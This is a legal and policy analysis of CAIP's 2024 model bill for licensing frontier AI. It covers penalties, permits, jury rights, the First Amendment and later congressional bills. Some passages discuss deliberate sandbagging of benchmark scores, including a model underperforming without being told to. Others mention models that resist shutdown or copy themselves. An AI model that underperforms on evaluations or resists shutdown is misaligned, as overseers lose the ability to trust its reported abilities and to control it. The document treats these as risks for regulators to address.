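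FXStreet's *AI safety group proposes criminal liability on developers* (2024) quotes Neeraj Agrawal, a cryptocurrency advocate, who said that CAIP was trying to create "criminal liability for developers of open source models". The bill would make anyone who publishes a high-concern model without a permit criminally liable, but most open-source models are in the lower tiers and don't need a permit.

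The offence also covers "using" a high-concern model. If a developer published one illegally, thousands of people might download and run it, and each could be guilty of a misdemeanour. Courts usually presume that a crime requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court threw out a man's conviction for having an unregistered machine gun because prosecutors hadn't had to prove that he knew his rifle could fire automatically. But the Court relied partly on the fact that the crime carried up to ten years in prison, and it has sometimes dropped the presumption for minor regulatory crimes. The bill should say that users are guilty only if they know what the model is.

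### The developer who never applies

Mowshowitz noted that the bill makes it a misdemeanour to improve a frontier model without applying for a permit, but a felony to train one after being denied a permit. "I do not love the incentives there," he wrote. A developer who intends to proceed whatever the agency decides therefore has a reason not to apply.

Suppose such a developer has a probability q of refusal, and that the chance of getting caught is the same either way. If it never applies, its managers risk up to one year in prison. If it applies, they risk nothing when the agency approves and up to 12 years when it refuses. Applying is the safer choice only if

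12 × q < 1

or if the chance of refusal is below about 8%. The developers whose models are most likely to fail therefore have the strongest reason to stay away. In practice the chance of getting caught would be higher after a refusal, since officials would be watching, and this makes applying even less attractive.

Jules Robins also complained to Mowshowitz about "relatively light punishments for some violations that could well be pivotal". A commenter on the forum copy of Mowshowitz's review thought some penalties were too weak.

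Other provisions narrow the gap. A developer might commit a separate offence for each permit it lacked, and it would still face lawsuits. If officials discovered the training run and issued an emergency order, ignoring the order would be a felony. General federal law caps a company's fine for a misdemeanour at $200,000, but a court can raise it to twice the company's gain or its victims' loss. None of these measures would help if officials found out only after the model was finished.

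The drafters may have thought that people who never apply for a permit often don't know they need one, whereas a developer who has been refused one must know the rules. A university, for example, might not realise that its model had become high-concern. Similarly, deliberately failing to file a tax return is a misdemeanour, but lying on one is a felony. In *Spies v. United States* (1943), however, the Supreme Court explained that failing to file can become part of the felony of tax evasion if the taxpayer also acts to hide the income, such as by keeping a second set of books. The same approach would suit the bill. A developer who knowingly trained a high-concern system without a permit, or hid the training, would commit a felony, and an honest mistake would remain a misdemeanour.

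Congress has also punished unlicensed activity more directly, by making it a federal felony to run an unlicensed money transfer business, with a sentence of up to five years. Reason (2025) describes a later federal AI bill that would fine developers $1 million a day for deploying a system without first complying with the bill's testing programme.

Mistakes like this are easy to make in a long draft. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* points out one in a 269-page bill that doubled the maximum fine for wire fraud to $2 million but capped the fine for fraud committed with AI at $1 million.

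### Deliberately low scores

Mowshowitz thought sabotaging a benchmark score "has to be a felony", because it amounts to lying on an application or worse. A developer that trains a model to score 78% when it could score 85% avoids all four permits, and officials never examine the model.

The score would also be narrowly true, since the model really did get 78%, so it would be harder to prosecute as a false statement. But the general law on lying to the government also covers hiding a fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". Volkswagen used a similar trick in its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly until they ended. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and one of its managers got seven years in prison. It would be strange to treat the same trick more lightly when it hides that a model could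 help with a biological weapon.

The crime would need a careful definition, though. A developer that removes texts on dangerous viruses from its training data may lower its model's score on a biology test and be glad to avoid the extra scrutiny. But the model has also become safer, which is what the drafters wanted. The felony should cover cases where the score falls but the ability remains.

A model might also underperform without anyone telling it to. The developer would then lack the intent required for sabotage, but it might still be guilty of recklessness if its staff saw signs that the model was underperforming and reported the score anyway.

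The distinction between a "false" application, which is a felony, and a "misleading" one, which is a misdemeanour, is just as hard to apply. If Northfield ran only easy tests and wrote that they had found no sign of its model helping with pathogens, the statement would be true but would still mislead the reader. Mowshowitz wasn't sure where the line should be. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is gentler. The California State Assembly's analysis lists a change that exempts false or misleading statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The knowledge requirement in CAIP's bill already protects most honest applicants.

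### Chip owners and agency staff

Green-Lowe challenged three of Chilson's claims in his reply but said nothing about the chip registry. People who have never heard of the registry could commit a crime by transferring a chip without the form. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had not known that Los Angeles required people with felony convictions to register with the police. In 1971 it upheld charges over unregistered hand grenades, because nobody should be surprised that the government regulates them. Owning a computer chip seems much more innocent than owning a grenade, so a court might well require proof that the owner knew about the form. Fines would be enough for individuals' first offences, with prison reserved for people who hide large purchases.

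The agency's employees would also commit a crime if they "willfully and intentionally" refused to do what the act requires of them. Chilson presents this as one of the bill's alarming features, but tax law has a similar provision. An Internal Revenue Service employee can get up to five years in prison for failing to perform a duty with intent to defeat the tax laws.

CAIP presumably wanted to stop officials who dislike the act from quietly ignoring it. The provision would do little against the most likely form of sabotage, which is approving nearly every application, because an Administrator who did that would still be making decisions, however bad. Presidents also control the Justice Department and would rarely let it prosecute their own appointees. A later President could have charges brought within the usual five-year limitations period, but that prospect might deter good candidates for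 the job as well as bad ones.

### Civil fines and the right to a jury

The agency could also collect civil fines, which don't require a criminal conviction. Chilson describes the agency's funding as "its imposed fines and fees", which suggests that the agency could impose fines itself, though he may only mean that it would keep money that courts ordered companies to pay.

If the agency does impose the penalties, it has a constitutional problem that arose after CAIP published the bill. The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, and his firm $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before one of its own judges. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (June 2024), the Supreme Court held six to three that he was entitled to a jury trial. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of case that English common-law courts used to hear. Jarkesy's case was of that kind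 because it involved fraud and a fine meant as punishment, which only those courts could impose.

The Court did not ban all agency fines. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) it had let a workplace safety agency fine employers without a jury, because Congress had created new duties that the common law never recognised. The majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished that case without overruling it. Fines under CAIP's bill would fall on both sides of the line:

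| Reason for the fine | Closest older claim | Jury needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a monthly test | None | Probably not |
| Failing to register a training run | None | Probably not |
| Misleading the agency in an application | Fraud | Probably |
| Injuring people through carelessness | Negligence | Probably |

The agency would therefore need a jury for some of the most serious cases. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the agency to sue in federal court for every fine. This would be slower, but the agency could still refuse or suspend permits in the meantime, since *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties. Going to court would also weaken Chilson's complaint that the agency has a reason to fine people, because a judge and jury would decide each case.

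Mowshowitz gives no figures for the bill's civil fines, but their size matters as much as the procedure. California lowered the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. Northfield would lose more by leaving its chips idle for two days than by paying the $1 million, so a frontier lab can treat a fine that small as an ordinary business expense.

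### Investigations

The "proactive" investigations that alarmed Chilson are sensible for a law that relies on developers to report their own test scores. Officials need to check that a company's reported score of 78% is accurate, because they can't punish violations they don't know about.

If a company ignores an ordinary agency's demand for documents, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand. *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) allows officials to get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a violation if they choose businesses under a neutral plan. FAISA could use such a plan to visit a few data centres at random each year.

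The bill's long list of crimes would make investigations harder. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them, and an engineer who knows that a permit condition was broken may be the one who broke it. A company has no such right and must hand over its records. Federal agencies can compel a witness to testify by granting immunity with the Attorney General's approval, but prosecutors then can't use that testimony against the witness. FAISA would often have to choose between finding out quickly what went wrong and punishing the people responsible.

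### Protection for whistleblowers

Section 17 protects whistleblowers. A developer that never applies for a permit can hide a training run from officials, but its staff will know about it and risk being fired if they report it. Mowshowitz's entire comment on the section was "yes, yes, obviously". The Center for AI Policy's press release describes it as protection for reporting "concerns or violations".

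The word "concerns" matters because most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, which doesn't help an employee who thinks a legal model is dangerous. Thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs made this point in an open letter two months after CAIP published the bill. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid staff to criticise the company over safety, and to set up anonymous ways of reporting problems. The act would make many dangerous practices illegal, so ordinary whistleblower laws would protect employees who report them, but a worrying test result in a medium-concern model might still not involve a violation.

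Under SB 53, for example, large developers must let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company and must update them monthly on the investigation, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Developers must also tell their directors and officers about the reports at least quarterly, except for any who are accused. But the legislature removed contractors from the law's protection. This is a serious gap, because labs often hire outsiders to test models for dangerous abilities, and those testers may be the first to find something wrong.

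The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Proposes 2024 AI Action Plan* separately called for whistleblower protections that respect trade secrets and might include payments for reporting risks. A 2016 federal law already protects employees who reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation. Congress would need to extend it to safety concerns. Employees would also need to know what they can take as evidence. Someone who copied a high-concern model's weights onto a drive to bring to FAISA would possess the weights without a permit and could lose the drive on the way.

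Whistleblower rewards are harder to design. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and in 2023 it paid one person $279 million. A similar scheme would reward people who reported secret training runs after they happened, when there was a fine to share, but not an employee who persuaded a lab to stop before it broke the law. FAISA could pay fixed rewards for useful warnings, whether or not they led to a fine.

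## How scholars, industry and safety advocates received it

Most of the published reactions to the bill came within days of its launch, from think-tank staff, bloggers and people who follow AI safety closely. Free-market analysts condemned it. Most readers who worry about AI catastrophes liked it, with reservations. AI companies and their trade associations seem to have said very little.

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that it should "SLAM the Overton window shut", referring to the range of policies that politicians can support without looking extreme. He hoped the bill would discredit the whole approach. Matt Mittelsteadt, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University,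 attacked the bill's severability clause.

Chilson's longer essay in Reason, published a month or two later, blamed the bill on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. He argued that some of its members value future lives so highly that even the smallest risk of extinction justifies almost any law. He cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It is fair to ask who funds a lobbying group, but this part of the essay has little to do with the bill, which would license frontier development rather than end it. His objections to particular clauses are much stronger.

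Jeremiah Johnson, a co-founder of the Center for New Liberalism, thought the bill was so incompetent that it would only hurt the cause of regulating AI, according to Mowshowitz's paraphrase. Mowshowitz suspected him of saying this in the hope of making it come true, and checked the claim with the political professional who liked the draft but not the idea of a new agency. The professional's opinion is evidence against the charge of incompetence, but even a well-drafted bill could hurt the cause politically.

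### Readers who wanted regulation

Mowshowitz published his review the day after the launch and called the bill forceful, flawed and thoughtful. He reduced it to eleven ideas and strongly agreed with seven, including monitoring hardware and training runs, requiring permits above some level of danger, and protecting whistleblowers. He had reservations about the other four: strict liability, the agency's broad discretion, the emergency powers and the choice to create a new agency. More generally, he worried that the bill required too much too soon and left the agency to determine many of the real costs.

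Jules Robins said the bill would be a "huge win" if Congress took it seriously as a starting point, but wasn't confident that it would. Robins also saw room for overreach, and doubted that any framework could adapt to unknown dangers without powers broad enough to abuse. This is a small and friendly sample, as Robins was the only person who answered Mowshowitz's request on Twitter for others to read the bill.

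The most useful criticism from this side came from a commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, who liked the bill's ideas but thought enacting it would almost certainly do more harm than good. The commenter counted "at least 50 or so" measures with no precedent in federal law, and compared the drafters to someone who has never written a recipe and invents one from scratch. A cook who changes everything at once, rather than one ingredient, can't tell what went wrong.

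The commenter doesn't list the 50, and some of the bill's odder provisions have precedents, such as the ban on loosening appliance standards and the crime of neglecting duties under the tax laws. But the point about learning still holds. CAIP had a partial answer, since it invited congressional offices to use only part of the draft. An office that wanted just the chip registry could have taken only section 12.

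### Industry and legal scholars

Companies had little reason to fight CAIP's bill because no member of Congress had introduced it, so their silence is not evidence that they found it acceptable. They were busy with California's SB 1047, which had a sponsor and was moving through the legislature. OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024.

Their response to milder proposals is a better guide. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of open-source developers and researchers, wrote to state legislative leaders that the RAISE Act would undermine New York's role as a hub for AI innovation. That act requires safety plans and incident reports but no permits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a tech industry group, who supported a federal draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and worried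 about trade secrets. Both groups would almost certainly have opposed a law that required permits as well as audits.

FXStreet suggested that the bill might explain a fall in five AI-related cryptocurrencies on 10 April. Bitcoin also fell that day after unexpectedly high American inflation figures, which are a likelier cause than a draft law without a sponsor. The article also quotes a LinkedIn post in which Marc Ross, CAIP's communications director, said the bill would "clamp down on open-source models". Green-Lowe later assured readers of Reason that the bill treated open source fairly, but Ross's wording probably made that harder to believe.

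Some legal scholarship challenges the kind of law CAIP wrote, though it isn't about this bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. CAIP's bill instead licenses each high-concern model separately. A regulator that supervised the whole company could review its security and testing once, and wouldn't have to decide whether a new feature made a new system. But a small company with a dangerous model might escape regulation under that approach, whereas CAIP's high-concern tier would cover it regardless of size.

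### Are the permits a prior restraint?

Duffield's charge is the most serious because it would defeat the bill however well Congress amended the details. Mowshowitz dismissed it without much analysis. He guessed correctly that Duffield worked for Cato, and complained that such critics always raise false alarms. He wanted someone to estimate how likely a court was to strike down each proposal.

The classic example of prior restraint, or official control of speech before it happens, was England's licensing of books before printing, which lapsed in 1695. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order against a scandal-mongering newspaper but said the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 the Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not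 met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint.

The case closest to the dangers that worry CAIP dates from 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and it never reached the Supreme Court.

These cases help Duffield only if an AI permit restricts speech, as a licence to publish a book would, rather than an activity such as running a nuclear reactor. A reactor operator also needs permission in advance, and few people think that violates the First Amendment.

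### What courts have said about code

In the 1990s the government controlled encryption software much as it controlled weapons, and people needed an export licence to post it on the internet because foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people can read, to explain ideas to each other. It held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide for adequate review by a judge.

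The court withdrew its opinion in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as having settled that code is speech, so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The original panel had also said that its decision did not cover all software, and had left open the status of code that only machines can read.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding precedent in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said judges should also consider what the code does when it runs. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the government's new rules.

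A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court showed how much that qualification could matter. A magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. They applied "intermediate scrutiny", under which a law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas and not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

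The encryption cases also undercut Duffield's word "unprecedented", because Americans once needed a federal licence to publish some kinds of software. But they could write the software and use it at home without one, and CAIP's bill would require permission for that too.

### What courts have said about AI output

In October 2025, *Reason* described speech protection for AI companies as legally ambiguous and named *Garcia v. Character Technologies* as a case that might clarify whether AI companies owe users a duty of care. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025, the trial judge said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to argue that its users had a right to receive it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court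 could rule.

The Supreme Court has come close to the question once. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority said that a social media company expresses itself when it uses its own content rules to choose which posts to show. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether that would still be true if the company left the choice to an AI. The law is clearer when a person uses AI to make something. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after a man who had made a parody video with AI sued.

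### Why the four permits differ

The government's position is strongest on hardware, because CAIP's hardware permit depends on how much computing a site can support, regardless of what its owner wants to say. A lab might compare the permit to the special tax on ink and paper that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983, but the Court rejected that tax because it singled out the press.

Training a model is closer to running an experiment than to publishing a paper. Since 2002 federal law has required laboratories to register before they work with the most dangerous germs and toxins, even though their research leads to published papers. A developer would reply that the government can't get around the First Amendment by stopping speech at an earlier stage. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2012, when it ruled that Illinois could not ban recording police officers in public,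 because a ban on recording also prevents publication. But someone who records an officer knows roughly what the recording will contain, whereas a training permit concerns what a future system might be able to do. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most to the permit requirement.

It matters whether a developer publishes its model weights. Keeping them on a company's own servers communicates nothing, so a rule requiring the company to guard them would be easy to defend. Publishing them looks much more like what Bernstein and Junger wanted to do, since researchers download open models to study and modify them. But a cryptographer can learn an idea by reading source code, and nobody can do that by reading billions of numbers. Mark and Scher's doubts about whether the First Amendment protects weights are reasonable, and judging by *Corley*, a court could protect them as speech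 and still uphold the limit.

Duffield's best argument concerns deployment. Developers train their chatbots to take some positions and avoid others, which resembles the editorial choices in *Moody*, and millions of people use the answers. If the agency refused a permit because a model would explain how to make a pathogen, it would be objecting to the content of the model's answers. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to restrictions based on content, which must serve a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means.

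Preventing mass deaths is a compelling purpose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding test and still upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even about peaceful activities. The agency would have more trouble justifying the means, because refusing the permit would also block the model's recipes, tax advice and poems. It would have to show that filtering out the dangerous answers would not be enough. It would have an easier case against a model that could break into computer networks by itself, because the danger would then lie in what the software does.

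The type of scrutiny also affects which procedural rules apply. The strict deadlines of *Freedman v. Maryland* apply to officials who judge content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in parks, the Court excused content-neutral permit schemes from those deadlines but still required clear standards. The bill's "reputation" factor would be a weakness under either rule.

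Recent Supreme Court decisions make it unlikely that a court would throw out the whole act at once. In *Moody*, the Court said someone who challenges a law in all its applications must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In January 2025, the Court unanimously upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It assumed the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and gave substantial weight to the government's judgment about national security.

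Duffield identified a real problem, but "abjectly unconstitutional" is far too strong for the bill as a whole. On the kind of scale Mowshowitz asked for, the hardware permits would very likely survive a constitutional challenge, and the training permits probably would. A court might or might not uphold a refusal to let someone publish weights. The deployment permits would be at serious risk of being struck down unless Congress set firm deadlines and told the agency to judge a model's capabilities rather than the content of its output.

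### Publishing a bill without sponsors

CAIP took its draft to the press before finding a friendly legislator, though advocacy groups often do the reverse. This divided people who agreed with CAIP about the dangers. Some feared that a bill with prison terms, emergency powers and no supporters in Congress would make everyone who worried about AI catastrophes look extreme. Funders of AI safety work have a similar fear about advocacy in general, and a former CAIP employee acknowledges in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down* that advocacy can backfire, for instance by making an issue partisan.

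Supporters made two arguments. Robins hoped that the bill would at least move the Overton window, since a strict proposal can make moderate ones look reasonable. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review argued that Congress would want a law quickly after a disaster, and CAIP would have one ready. On that view, weakening the bill to improve its chances in 2024 would have been a mistake, because every other lobbyist offered watered-down bills.

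Events in the first months don't support either side very well. IAPP's *US senators to introduce legislation creating licensing regime for advanced AI systems* reports that Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell were planning a licensing bill for advanced models. It also mentions a bipartisan letter from senators proposing federal oversight of catastrophic risks, apparently the one Mitt Romney and three colleagues sent a week after CAIP's launch. CAIP's bill can't have inspired that framework, because senators take longer than a week to agree on one, but the launch evidently didn't deter them either.

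In May 2024 four senators, including Young and the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, published a plan for AI legislation that left the work to individual committees. In the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), Green-Lowe complained that "the roadmap has no destination". CAIP's bill had not by then widened what Senate leaders would consider.

CAIP kept its access to Congress. The former employee reports more than 400 meetings with congressional staff over the group's two years, and says offices accepted its edits to a draft bill three times. In its fundraising appeal, *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, the group called the model legislation its biggest accomplishment and said that several offices had invited it to suggest changes to their bills. These are the group's own claims, and staff often take meetings out of politeness, but they count against the idea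 that the bill had made offices unwilling to deal with CAIP. Asked whether the work had an impact, the former employee answers that "we don't really know".

Chilson hoped the window would slam shut, but it has not. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers of advanced AI submit their models to the Energy Department for testing and approval. In 2026, according to commentary on the Institute for Law & AI's website, senior Trump administration officials considered a mandatory licensing system like the FDA's. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that in June the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily.

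Licensing is still contested. IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that a June 2026 House draft relies on private audits after training and gives no agency the power to block a model's release.

CAIP deserves little credit for the change. Officials who had dismissed the risks for months changed course after seeing how well new models could hack, which they would have seen without any model bill. The argument about having a text ready for a crisis is more plausible, but CAIP closed in 2025, so it could not explain its draft when the crisis came.

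### The rest of the world

One commenter on *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* complained that the bill overlooks other countries. The commenter was thinking of human extinction, and argued that if a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, it would do so wherever it was built, so a law covering only American labs would just change who was to blame. They expected less regulated countries to overtake the United States, citing Russia, which invented its own drugs without an FDA, and France, which built an impressive nuclear industry without America's nuclear regulator. They proposed a worldwide version of FAISA, with someone in every American consulate working on the deal.

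The French example partly works against the argument. France had a nuclear safety authority and still built dozens of reactors quickly, so a country can license a technology without stopping it.

How much ground American labs would lose depends on the delay. In the Northfield example, the company would have released its model around day 60 without the act, after a month of training and a month of tests. With the act, and an agency that met every deadline, it would do so on day 210:

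210 − 60 = 150 days

That is about five months. Epoch AI has estimated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and at times by only four. A five-month delay would use up most of that lead, or all of it when the lead is only four months. But the delay wouldn't keep growing if labs applied early and worked on the next model while they waited.

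Another commenter replied that America is good at setting trends and that many countries would probably copy its rules. The original commenter didn't believe that hostile countries such as North Korea would. Some history supports the more optimistic view. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol committed other countries to cut them. American diplomats would have struggled to ask for that treaty if their own country had done nothing. But the ozone layer could survive a few countries joining late, whereas the original commenter fears that a single reckless AI project would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

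The second commenter also argued that it is morally better not to be the one who kills everyone, even if someone else might. A third rejected this, saying that a country should do whatever most reduces the total risk, even if that raises the chance that its own AI causes the disaster. Someone who accepts this reasoning could oppose the bill on safety grounds if they believed American labs would be more careful than whoever overtook them.

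The bill does omit international measures, but it corresponds only to the legislative part of the Gladstone plan, which dealt with international agreements separately. Congress can't legislate for Chinese labs, but in about a page the bill could have directed the State Department to seek matching rules abroad and required the Administrator to report on progress each year.

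## Later bills and how much they owe to the act

Since April 2024 members of Congress have introduced several bills that would make frontier developers report to a federal office, submit their models for testing or stop work if the government orders it. CAIP's act contains all of these ideas, but most of them were circulating in Washington before CAIP published it. A later bill may resemble the act because its drafters copied from it or because both drew on the same sources.

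The best evidence of influence would be a drafter who says that they worked from CAIP's text. Shared wording would be nearly as good, provided the words are unusual. A feature that appears in the act and in a later bill, but nowhere earlier, would also count. How much it counts depends on how likely the drafters were to arrive at it by themselves:

odds of copying afterwards = odds before × P(feature if copied) / P(feature if not copied)

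Suppose the odds that a Senate office used the act to draft its bill are one to four. The bill would probably include a threshold based on training compute either way, so finding one leaves the odds unchanged. The act's rule that a developer must stop training once its model scores 80% on a benchmark is much more unusual. If an office that copied the act would keep this rule one time in five, and an independent office would invent it one time in a thousand, finding it would multiply the odds by 200, to 50 to one. We would learn little from its absence, because most offices that copied the act would have dropped the rule.

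### CAIP's smaller agenda and its rewrite

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was the first to move away from the act. On 24 July 2024, fifteen weeks after the act's launch, it offered Congress a plan of three short proposals on cybersecurity standards, emergency preparedness and whistleblower protection. The plan did not mention permits. CAIP said that the election and a short congressional calendar made major legislation hard to pass.

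The Responsible AI Act (RAIA) of 29 April 2025 brought back permits, and is the only later bill that certainly descends from the 2024 act. The Center for AI Policy kept the main structure, with a new federal agency (now called the Frontier AI Administration), permits for deployment, liability rules and emergency powers. The biggest change was in who examines the models. The 2024 act would have had a panel of officials judge each application with help from private evaluators, while RAIA would first require independent auditors to certify that a model had adequate safeguards. The agency would then review the audit, and could demand more safeguards before issuing the permit.

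This would save the agency a lot of work, since its staff could check an auditor's tests instead of designing and running their own. It would also make the system depend on the auditors' independence.

RAIA, the rewrite of the 2024 act, treats data centres more sensibly than the original did. The 2024 act would score applicants for a hardware permit on customer checks, cybersecurity and protection against theft, so a high score on one could offset a failure on another. RAIA sets minimum standards for each, so a data centre with excellent protection against theft would still fail if it didn't check who its customers were.

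RAIA also covers far fewer developers. It uses a threshold of 10^26 operations in some of its definitions, a hundred times the 2024 figure, and exempts anyone who spends less than $1 billion on training. The second limit is the stricter one. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is enough for about

5 × 10^8 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 = 7.2 × 10^26 operations.

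A developer could therefore use well over 10^26 operations and still be exempt, unless the $1 billion includes salaries, data and failed experiments as well as computing.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, illustrates what the exemption leaves unregulated. Its developers put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, and the usual rule of thumb puts the computation at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The model scored above 88% on MMLU. Under the 2024 act, an American company that trained it would have had to register, and would have needed permits if MMLU was on the agency's list. RAIA would have required nothing of the same company. That is a fair result if the model is harmless, and CAIP's critics had complained for two years about rules that covered harmless models. But RAIA would also exempt a cheap model with a dangerous ability, which the 2024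 act's high-concern tier was meant to cover.

CAIP seems to have softened its position on liability. The 2024 act would have made developers pay for harm even if they had been careful, whereas the announcement of RAIA describes "a standard of care", a term from negligence law.

### Whether the rewrite would last

In a 2025 online discussion, a critic raised a new complaint about RAIA's narrower definitions. The critic argued that the bill was not future-proof because it wrote technical numbers into the statute and Congress seldom repeals a law. The critic predicted that the bill would at first cover models nobody meant to regulate, as ordinary systems passed 10^26 operations, and might later cover no dangerous ones, as better algorithms let the most capable models stay below that threshold. The critic thought Congress should define frontier AI broadly and let the agency set the numbers.

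One supporter of CAIP replied that Congress could always pass another law, and that no bill can foresee everything. CAIP gave a better answer by quoting the bill's rulemaking section, which lets the Administrator change any technical threshold and lists improvements in algorithms as a reason to do so. The bill also creates a Deputy Administrator for Standards, whose main job would be to keep the rules up to date.

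CAIP was right about its text, but the critic's prediction about algorithms is still serious, because a power to update a threshold is useful only if somebody uses it in time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a run of 10^25 operations in mid-2027 would match the performance of a run of 10^26 in April 2025. At that rate, an agency that took two years to set itself up would start with a threshold that was already eight times too high.

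The complaint is also the opposite of Chilson's. He thought the 2024 act gave the agency far too much freedom, so a drafter can't satisfy both critics.

CAIP had little time to defend the rewrite before it shut down in 2025. In May of that year, Green-Lowe appealed for donations, explaining that the group's usual funders had turned it down and that it would soon have to close.

### Three bills in Congress

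The table compares the act with three bills that members of Congress did introduce.

| | CAIP's act (April 2024) | Romney bill (December 2024) | Hawley–Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | New independent agency | New office in the Commerce Department | New programme in the Energy Department | New Under Secretary in the Commerce Department |
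| Trigger | 10^24 operations to register; dangerous or frontier capabilities for permits | More than 10^26 operations, if the model is general-purpose or built for certain dangerous fields | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies |
| Approval before release | Permit required | Office may review a model and prohibit its release | Developer must take part in testing, but the model need not pass | None |
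| Emergency power | Administrator, then President | None | None | Secretary of Commerce, for 45 days and then 90 |
| Penalties | Prison, fines and lawsuits | Up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model; up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order, with criminal charges if wilful |
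| Status in December 2026 | Never introduced | Lapsed in January 2025 | No recorded action since referral to committee | In committee; a co-author is rewriting it |

The later bills differ from the act most in their thresholds. Northfield, the fictional company from the permit example, would use about 6.6 × 10^25 operations if it trained its model on its 16,000 chips for four months. CAIP's act would require it to register and test the model, and then to get four permits once a score reached 80%. None of the three congressional bills would apply to it.

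### The Romney bill

Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) on 19 December with four colleagues, two of them Democrats. Under the bill, a developer would test its model with an evaluation designed by a new office and send in the results. The office could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. If it found that the developer had not done enough about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who would also have 90 days.

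This is a power of veto rather than a licence. The office "may" review a model but doesn't have to, and the text sets no waiting period for the developer, though the Secretary could add one by regulation. Without one, a company could notify the office and publish its model's weights the next day, which would make any later prohibition useless.

The bill also leaves out the danger that most worried CAIP, a model that resists shutdown or copies itself to other computers. The office could require tests only for the five listed risks, so this behavior would be covered only if it involved something like a cyberattack. Developers would not need approval to train models or use them internally, although they would have to meet standards for testing and security.

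Its rules on hardware are closer to the act's. Companies would report any data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second, and sellers of advanced chips would check the identity of foreign customers. It takes about 100,000 H100s to reach that speed if one counts 16-bit operations, or half as many if one counts 8-bit operations, and the bill doesn't specify which. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, a data centre of that size could train a model of 10^26 operations in

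10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or 29 days. Registering large sites in this way would spare the owners of single chips the forms that Chilson complained about, but a company could avoid it by dividing its chips among several smaller sites.

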